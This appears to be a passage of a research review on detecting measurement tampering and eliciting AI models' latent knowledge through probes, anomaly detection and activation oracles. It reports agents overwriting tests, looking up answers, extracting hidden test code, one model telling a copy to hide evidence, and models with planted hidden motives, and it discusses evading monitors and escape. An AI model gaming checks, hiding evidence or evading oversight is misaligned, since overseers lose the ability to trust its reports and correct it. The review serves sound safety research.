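The researchers did supply two other pieces of knowledge. They set the bound at 0.1, which matched the share of fake positives among the untrusted examples (about 10%). They also specified the direction in which the heads should disagree, since fake positives have good measurements and a bad outcome. Knowing the direction also makes it possible to choose the right head without labelling any disputed cases, because it is the one that answers "no" where the heads disagree.

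Trainers of a real vault would roughly know the second fact, since the search favours hidden thefts over false ones, but they would not know how common hidden thefts are. A pessimistic head could also be raising false alarms.

| Technique | Diamond programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence probe, original result | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Evidence probe, rerun in 2025 | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| ACE, no untrusted measurements | within 0.01 of the rerun | below the evidence probe, well above the baselines |
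| DivDis, no untrusted measurements | below ACE | further below ACE |

The original figures are the ones Daniels and colleagues cite. The one for diamonds is slightly higher than the 0.93 in an appendix of the original paper. Each new result is an average over eight random seeds.

ACE came within a point of the evidence probe on the diamond programs, which is a strong result for a method that had less data. It suggests that the evidence probe's extra information wasn't necessary there, and that "the diamond is in the list" is among the first few rules this network tends to learn. The result also matters because ACE could still run in cases where tampering never fails halfway, which would leave the evidence probe with nothing to train on.

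The most surprising result in the table is the evidence probe's score on the stories, which rose from 0.86 to 0.961 with what was meant to be the same technique. The share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 14% to about 4%. Daniels and colleagues suspect the cause was small differences in the measurement predictor's starting state and the order of its training data, but they can't rule out something more substantial. They advise against comparing their scores directly with the older ones. If the choice of predictor can move a score by ten points, small gaps between techniques in either paper mean little, and a trainer with only one predictor can't tell whether it happens to give unusually good results.

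In these data, all the untrusted examples are harder than the trusted ones, not only the fake positives. ACE's heads could therefore learn to disagree about hard examples in general, including those where the outcome and the measurements match. Daniels and colleagues propose penalising differences between the activations for trusted and untrusted examples, but they haven't tested this.

### Consistency methods

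Neither paper tests a consistency method such as Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on the tampering data. Roger and colleagues only suggest that the data would suit methods that rely on known facts about a model's concepts, such as CCS, which uses negation. The evidence probe uses inconsistency between instruments, not between a model's answers.

CCS would probably do badly here. Its loss can't distinguish "the diamond is in the vault" from "all the measurements are good", and the second is likely to be salient because the researchers trained the predictor to output it. CCS might do better after PACE's deletion step, which removes the linear trace of the combined measurement.

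Roger and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting tampering than about eliciting knowledge in general. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a post by the same team, argues that tampering detection is more likely to work than learning from weak supervision in general. Their paper gives two reasons, both of which require more than a single yes-or-no reading. Failed tampering may leave traces, and when several measurements agree, the predictor may predict that agreement in a different way if the diamond is there than if something has faked the readings.

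## Do real cases of tampering resemble the test data?

The best results on measurement tampering came from data that researchers had built to contain useful clues. The same techniques would catch an AI system that tampered unprompted only if it left similar clues. In an appendix, Roger and colleagues describe what these clues might be and why they might make tampering easier to detect than other hidden knowledge, a view they call "quite speculative".

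### Measurements that are hard to fool together

The arguments in the appendix need more than a single yes-or-no reading, but the readings can all come from one instrument. Video from one camera, for example, contains a lot of information, and a fake has to get all of it right.

When the diamond is in the vault, the sensor readings agree because they all respond to it. If they still agree when it is gone, something else must be the cause. Exclusion fine-tuning is meant to exploit this difference. Roger and colleagues explain the idea with an imaginary robot, Rob, who knows exactly how the predictor works on trusted examples and nothing else. Rob studies how the predictor comes to forecast a good reading for the first sensor, then tries to guess its forecasts for the others. On a real positive, he recognises the step that computes whether the diamond is there, so he expects the other forecasts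 to be good too. But on a fake positive, he finds an unfamiliar computation and can't guess.

This fails if the predictor never computes the outcome, which may happen with function correctness. It also fails if the predictor handles the stronger AI's clips in an entirely new way, because real positives then look as strange to Rob as fake ones.

### Failed attempts that leave mixed readings

Evidence probing depends on tampering sometimes going wrong. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, their footage is plainly inconsistent. An honest plan that goes wrong usually produces bad readings everywhere.

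How often mixed readings occur depends on how the tampering works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan removes the diamond and has to fool three sensors, with an independent 90% chance of fooling each one. It fools all three in 73% of attempts and only some in 27%, which produces mixed readings. If the chance is 99% per sensor, mixed readings occur in only 3% of attempts. If one hack controls all three sensors, the readings are never mixed, no matter how often the hack fails.

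Training also makes mixed readings rarer, because a system that gets no reward for them learns to avoid them. Roger and colleagues suggest two ways to get more mixed readings. People could stage partial tampering, which may be feasible even if they can't fool every sensor, or trainers could reward a copy of the system for tampering in a setting where this does little damage. Staged examples, like the trusted operator's labels, include only tricks that people can think of.

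Tampering by outsiders causes a different problem. Suppose a thief tries to tamper with the sensors and the AI stops him. The diamond is safe, but the sensor readings could have been inconsistent, just as they could when tampering succeeds. A detector that looks for signs of attempted tampering can't distinguish the two cases, so trainers couldn't use it to teach the AI to protect the sensors.

Roger and colleagues think the diamond programs and the stories contain realistic clues of this kind, but that text properties and function correctness do not. Their techniques did badly on those last two data sets, and none beat the simplest baselines on function correctness. They can't tell whether this is because the techniques are weak or because the data are unrealistic. Yet they describe function correctness as the only one of the four data sets close to a problem that developers would soon face.

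### A trusted set without tampering

Every technique relies on trusted examples, except using the measurement predictor unchanged. If a successful theft gets into the trusted set, it will be labelled "good", like the mislabelled glass copies. An evidence probe would then learn to treat that trick as normal.

Roger and colleagues suggest that developers could collect trusted examples early in training. If an AI first learns to imitate human demonstrations, people can understand its actions well enough at that stage to rule out tampering. Reinforcement learning may later make its behaviour hard to follow. The trusted examples would then come from an earlier, more human-like system than the one the detector has to check.

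The techniques are meant to work without labelled examples of successful tampering. Labelling one would require an extra measurement, such as a person's judgement, and the techniques should work even when the AI can fool that measurement too.

### The case for starting with tampering

Roger and colleagues think tampering is the part of eliciting latent knowledge that best combines importance and tractability. They consider it tractable because of the structural clues, and important because people could supervise many powerful systems if they could trust their instruments.

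Roger and colleagues imagine giving a human overseer robust, redundant measurements of every consequence that matters for judging the AI's actions, then using a tampering detector to train the AI to leave those measurements alone. For instance, the main dangers with an AI that runs a power plant include that it resells electricity it bought instead of generating any, or that it hacks the meters. Both have concrete effects that instruments could record. Roger and colleagues think a good detector would solve the elicitation problem in nearly all ordinary cases like this, but not in the worst case that Christiano and colleagues want to cover.

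Some actions are too dangerous to try out. For these, the overseer could look at the AI's forecast of the measurements and run the detector on it. But the detector would have to be very reliable, and it would add little safety if it tended to fail when the AI attempted something catastrophic.

The scheme covers only consequences that appear soon, perhaps within a week, and that people can clearly recognise. Roger and colleagues give AI alignment research as an example of a task that doesn't fit. If people can recognise a finished solution but can't judge the steps towards it, even a perfect tampering detector wouldn't reveal that an AI was avoiding good work.

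### Objections

One researcher who has used the data sets thinks such examples are typical. In this researcher's view, the case for importance is overstated because nobody can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do. The disagreement is about how many tasks resemble the power plant and how many resemble alignment research, and the experiments provide no evidence on that.

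The same researcher finds the definition of tampering unclear. Roger and colleagues present tampering as one kind of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the stated goal without doing what its designers wanted. This leaves unclear how tampering differs from other kinds of specification gaming, and in what sense the measurements are robust. The objection applies to one of their own data sets. The function that doubles its first number passes because the tests are incomplete, and nothing has interfered with them, so there is no interference for a probe to detect.

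Another reader asked about effects that no instrument measures, giving the extreme case of an AI that runs a power plant and might take over the world to keep anyone from shutting the plant down. One of the researchers replied that a gradual takeover would begin with measurable effects on the small part of the world the AI could already reach. The researcher added that an escape in a few actions would be a high-stakes failure, which needs separate precautions. The reader found preventing escape promising but had trouble imagining sensors that could detect an escape.

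An AI might also tamper even when the diamond is safe, to make real and fake positives harder to tell apart. The reply to this concern was that such tampering would mostly cause false alarms, and the AI would lose reward for them.

### What current agents do

In 2023, Roger and colleagues had to write the tampering themselves, but AI agents now game their evaluations on their own. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in late 2025 that agents had searched the internet for the answers to cybersecurity exercises. In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues examined 464 successful runs on the same exercises and found that in 16 of them (3.4%), the agent had looked up a published solution or overwritten tests.

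The paper also describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built to expose a weakness in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The agent scored 100% by inserting code that made every test report a pass. This shows how easily one trick can falsify every measurement at once, but it isn't evidence of what models do unprompted, since the researchers designed the agent to cheat.

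Overwriting a test isn't always cheating. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheatBench* that when tests contradict each other, a model may repair them and openly say so. They therefore designed tasks that seem possible to complete honestly, and planted an opportunity to cheat in most of them. For example, an agent that has to work out a photograph's location from the image can find a file with the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it reads the file, but not if it only notices it.

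Across ten categories of task, the cheating scores of nine current agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. The wording of the task had a large effect. An earlier prompt for a chess task asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues instead asked them to demonstrate their ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it.

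### How METR's result depends on cheating

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered the problem while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

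| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long and informative tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The standard method also depends on METR detecting the cheating, since any it missed would count as success and make the estimate too high.

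OpenAI made similar observations. In its system card, the company acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks", as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

These attacks on hidden tests also make one feature of the 2023 data look less artificial. For function correctness, Roger and colleagues showed the predictor the test cases, a setup they called very unrealistic. They thought only much more powerful systems could predict how people would test them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract that information from the test environment instead of predicting it.

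### Would a person have noticed?

None of the following cases helps distinguish the direct reporter from the human-simulating reporter, because a person could have noticed the problem in each one.

| Behaviour | Did it falsify a measurement? | How a person could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting code that makes every test pass | yes | reading the code |
| Looking up a published solution | no | reading the agent's searches |
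| Extracting source code with the expected answer | no | reading the record of the run |
| Reading a colleague's protein designs | no | reading the agent's commands |
| Faking a 3D rendering with an image generator | yes, if buyers judge the work by the picture | examining the delivered work |

The protein case is from CheatBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next command. The rendering case is from an earlier project on freelance work, which Mantas Mazeika, one of the CheatBench researchers, described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A reporter that simulates a careful person with access to the full record would describe all five cases correctly.

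The table also shows that much of this behaviour isn't measurement tampering. For example, an agent that reads the coordinates of a photograph submits the right coordinates. The score is accurate, but it no longer measures the skill being tested. Techniques based on detecting a conflict between the readings and the outcome wouldn't detect this, because there is no conflict.

These cases could still make a useful test if researchers withheld some of the evidence. For instance, they could train a reporter on labels from people who see only whether a run passed its tests, using only runs in which a pass meant an honest solution. They could then ask it about runs in which an agent had rewritten the tests, and grade its answers against the full records. A reporter that simulates the labellers would call these runs successful, while a direct reporter would not. Unlike the diamond programs, the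 test would use tampering that no researcher had scripted. But it couldn't rule out a reporter that simulates someone who has read the full records.

### Cases that nobody has found

We know about these cases because somebody noticed them, so they can't show how often agents tamper in ways people would miss. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score on their benchmark means only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

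METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI caught and reported incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. But METR said it might become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

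The 2023 data differ from current practice mainly because Roger and colleagues used fixed examples and trained no system to evade their detectors, which they list as a limitation. Developers who reward an agent for passing a detector's checks may teach it to evade the checks instead of to stop tampering. Phan and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic reversed a training run after its agents had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, which people could see.

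Some recent models show very little gaming. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the startup Gray Swan measured a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model could get the lower figure because it had stopped gaming its tests or because it gamed them in ways the graders missed. METR says that evaluators can't tell from pre-release testing whether a model is merely getting better at evading monitoring, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

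## Can a model's internal workings show which reporter was learned?

The direct reporter and the human-simulating reporter both output "safe" when the diamond is untouched, but they compute that answer differently. If researchers could examine those computations, they might be able to tell the reporters apart without labeled examples of hidden theft. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule this out. Some researchers try to flag answers that a model computes in an unusual way, and others train a second model to describe activations in words.

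### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022, Paul Christiano proposed flagging unusual computations. The method starts with clips in which nobody has tampered with anything. For these clips, the predictor often forecasts a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond that looks consistent from several cameras and barely changes between frames. Researchers would find an explanation of how the network's weights produce this pattern and treat it as the normal reason for a diamond to appear. When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new clip, they would test whether the same explanation accounts for it.

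Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the forecast footage looks just like footage of a safe diamond. Normally the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Here the arrangement has changed, and the image stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The method flags the clip because the normal explanation doesn't apply.

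Unlike ordinary outlier detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this method looks for unusual processing. The researchers would have to trace that processing back into the predictor. Whenever a human-simulating reporter answers "safe", the immediate reason is that the footage would convince a person. If the researchers examined only the step from footage to answer, they would find nothing unusual about a hidden theft, because the unusual part is how the predictor arrived at the footage.

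### Allowing for several reasons

A real network may have many ways of arriving at the same forecast. Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the share of forecast diamonds that reason *k* accounts for in training, and let ε be larger than the total share of all bad reasons. ARC calls a set of reasons *S* "plausibly good" if

Σ<sub>*k* in *S*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* ≥ (1 − ε) Σ<sub>all *k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>*

For a new clip, the method finds the plausibly good set that explains the forecast least well. If even that set explains the forecast, the clip passes.

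Here is an example with invented numbers and ε = 1%:

| Reason for the diamond on camera | Share in training |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 70% |
| A guard stops the thief | 29.5% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.5% |

Tampering can have a small share even if no training clip contains any, because the predictor may assign it some probability. The first two reasons cover 99.5%, so they form a plausibly good set. That set doesn't explain a diamond that appears because of tampering, so the method rejects the clip without the trainers having to say which reason is bad. Every plausibly good set includes the guard, so the method accepts a clip in which the guard stops a thief.

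ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and Christiano expected that finding explanations inside a network would be hard and might be impossible. He was still fairly optimistic, partly because in the known hard cases, gradient descent seemed unable to learn the direct reporter even with correct labels.

### A harmless plan with an unusual cause

Suppose thieves were so rare in training that guards account for only 0.4% of the forecast diamonds, while "nobody tries to steal it" accounts for 99.1%. That reason alone is then a plausibly good set, so the method rejects the guard along with the tampering. In the vault, the stronger AI might protect all 120 safe diamonds with a defence nobody has seen before. The method would then reject those 120 clips as well as the 40 hidden thefts.

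ARC acknowledges this problem. In a comment on Christiano's 2022 post, the user Vaniver argued that the typical important case is one where we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. For some other uses, sending flagged cases to a person may be enough, but if a theft is hidden, the diamond will still look safe to that person.

A possible fix uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If a new defence keeps the diamond safe, the diamond's presence causes both good readings, as it did in training. Tampering produces the same readings without relying on the diamond. The method could therefore look for the shared cause that normally produces both readings, and accept any plan that works through it. ARC thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation but put it aside until the basic definitions were settled. ARC saw no way to fix the problem with only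 one sensor.

### Anomaly scores on quirky models

Experiments have replaced explanations with statistics. Mallen and colleagues used their quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. They collected the outputs of probes on every layer into a vector *x*, then computed the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors on Alice's easy questions. The anomaly score for a new question was the Mahalanobis distance

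√[(*x* − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − μ)]

which measures distance from the mean relative to the usual variation. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, although the detector had seen no examples from Bob.

The trusted set also contained no name but Alice's, so the detector might have been detecting the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) checked this by using 16 names for each character and testing the detectors on names absent from the trusted set. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis score did no better on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse. The best detector, which also used unlabelled test questions, averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

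To catch a hidden theft, a detector must respond to the reasons behind an answer, even when the answer itself would be the same. On questions where both characters would give the same answer, the best detector still scored 0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama. That is encouraging, but fine-tuning had taught the models which names belong to which character. The detector may have found the model's representation of "this is a Bob-like name" instead of the faulty reasoning, and a theft from the vault would come with no such cue.

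### Asking another model

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder symbols and a question, such as "Is this statement true?". At each placeholder, the researchers take an activation *v* from the other model, rescale it, and add it to the oracle's own activation *h*:

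*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| *v* / |*v*|

The training data had about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for the words just before or after the place the activations came from. The researchers knew the answers because they had the text, which the oracle did not see.

They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In the game of Taboo, each of 20 models gives hints about a word without stating it. Some of the other models infer the user's gender and deny knowing it, and others follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle found 21% of the Taboo words, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, and was right about 59% of the encoded instructions, compared with 52%. Its training had included no activations from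 fine-tuned models. The encoded instructions are the weaker test because they are in the prompt, where a reader could decode them.

In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a name. It identified attributes such as a favourite food about 14% of the time in open models and 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5. It often gave wrong answers, and the researchers had not trained it to express uncertainty.

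### Reconstructing the text

An oracle can answer many questions by working out from the activations what the text said, then answering as any reader would, without interpreting anything beyond the text. Researchers call this text inversion, and it closely resembles what the human-simulating reporter does with the footage.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, designed a test in which text inversion would fail. They gave Qwen 3 32B problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number. From its reasoning they took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared naturally in both situations. The model's state should have differed between the two situations even though the words were the same. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. This counts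 against the oracle only if the activations at those phrases still encoded whether the problem was complete.

An oracle's own knowledge is another confound. When Qwen withheld facts about politically sensitive events in China, its oracle could often supply them, but an ordinary copy of Qwen given only the conversation did about as well. Sometimes the oracle supplied more of them when it received no activations.

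One result was more favourable. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards the concept of a pirate, so weakly that its text hardly changed. The oracle detected this shift, which a language model reading the text missed.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the earlier part, and asked it about the later part. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. These questions make text inversion harder, but their answers come from what the model goes on to write, so the method has no answer to train on if the model never writes about a hidden theft.

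They also argue that some of the earlier failures came from a bias toward answering "No". On one sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. This bias can't fully explain Jakkli and colleagues' result on their own sycophancy test, because their score of 0.60 was already an AUROC, though from only 20 prompts.

Bauer and colleagues still found frequent false answers. They suggest sampling ten answers to each question and keeping the question only if at least eight agree. On Taboo, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the items. The filter removes unstable guesses, but it also keeps the answers of an oracle that reliably reports what a person would think.

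### Descriptions without labels

All these oracles depend on training questions whose answers people can obtain. Suppose the trainers teach an oracle about the vault using easy clips. It might learn to translate the predictor's inference about the diamond, or it might learn to recover the forecast footage and say what a person would expect the activations to mean. Both oracles would fit the labels but differ on the hidden thefts. The trainers would therefore need another way to choose between the oracles before they could use one to choose between the reporters.

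Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, recognise that supervised tools have this limit and avoid labelled answers in their main training stage. One model turns an activation *h* into a description *z*, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

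|*h* − *R*(*z*)|<sup>2</sup>

where *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The descriptions eventually allowed the second model to recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. As in the ELK prize proposals that rewarded answers another AI could use, the two models might develop a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that the descriptions contained little hidden code. The researchers think much longer training could still produce one.

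In the vault, this training would reward a description for mentioning the theft if that helped to rebuild the activation, even though nobody could label the clip. This is an advantage over a supervised oracle, but the reward might be small. To use invented numbers, a description of the footage might recover 70% of the variation, and a sentence about the theft only another 1%. That sentence would also compete for space, because the description's length is limited.

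Reconstruction also doesn't require words to keep their ordinary meanings. Early attempts sometimes produced garbled text, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces "unknown biases". Training therefore starts with expectations about what activations ought to mean, and later training may not remove them.

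The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text. Claims that recur at neighbouring words are more likely to be true, and removing true claims harms reconstruction more than removing false ones, though only on average. The researchers could check these patterns for claims about the text, but not for claims about what the model believes.

### Facts that researchers have planted

Researchers can work around the lack of known answers by planting a fact in a test model. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score its responses. They report that an automated investigator without access to the data that planted the motive found it 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

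Such tests are most informative when the visible text doesn't reveal the secret. If two Taboo models have different secret words but produce the same text, a tool that reports what a reader of the text would conclude must give the same answer for both. A tool that consistently names the right word for each must be using something else in the activations. However, people can plant only facts they can describe, so success with secret words is weak evidence that a tool would reveal a trick with transistors that no human understands. Fine-tuning may also leave traces that are easier to read than knowledge from ordinary training. To reduce this risk, the Taboo and gender models were trained on data that was 90% ordinary conversation.

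### Changing the model's state

When nobody knows what a model believes, researchers can try to change the belief and see whether the description changes too. Anthropic reports signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote tests to look more realistic, which tended to reduce these signs. But a reader would also find the rewritten tests less suspicious, so a tool that reconstructs the text could produce the same pattern. Their third check is stronger because it changes the model's activations without changing the text. Adding a direction associated with being tested made the signs more frequent, and subtracting it made them less frequent. This shows only that the measure changes as expected, and the researchers don't claim that 26% is an accurate estimate of how often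 Claude believes it is being tested.

The researchers could also edit a description and predict what the model would do. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they replaced the description's references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common new endings. In another experiment, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers, but a user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number. This effect is harder to explain as the edit simply promoting a word, though the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up.

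A similar edit could test what "the diamond is safe" refers to in the vault example. Suppose the predictor also forecasts what a jeweller will find the next morning. If the words refer to the real diamond, changing them to "the diamond is gone" should change the forecast of the jeweller's finding. If they refer to whether the thing on camera would pass for a diamond, the edit should change the predicted picture as well. The trainers don't need a label for any hidden theft to run this test, but it works only where the two meanings imply different forecasts. As with Abram Demski's prize entry, the edit might also work through a code instead of the predictor's ordinary representation of the diamond.
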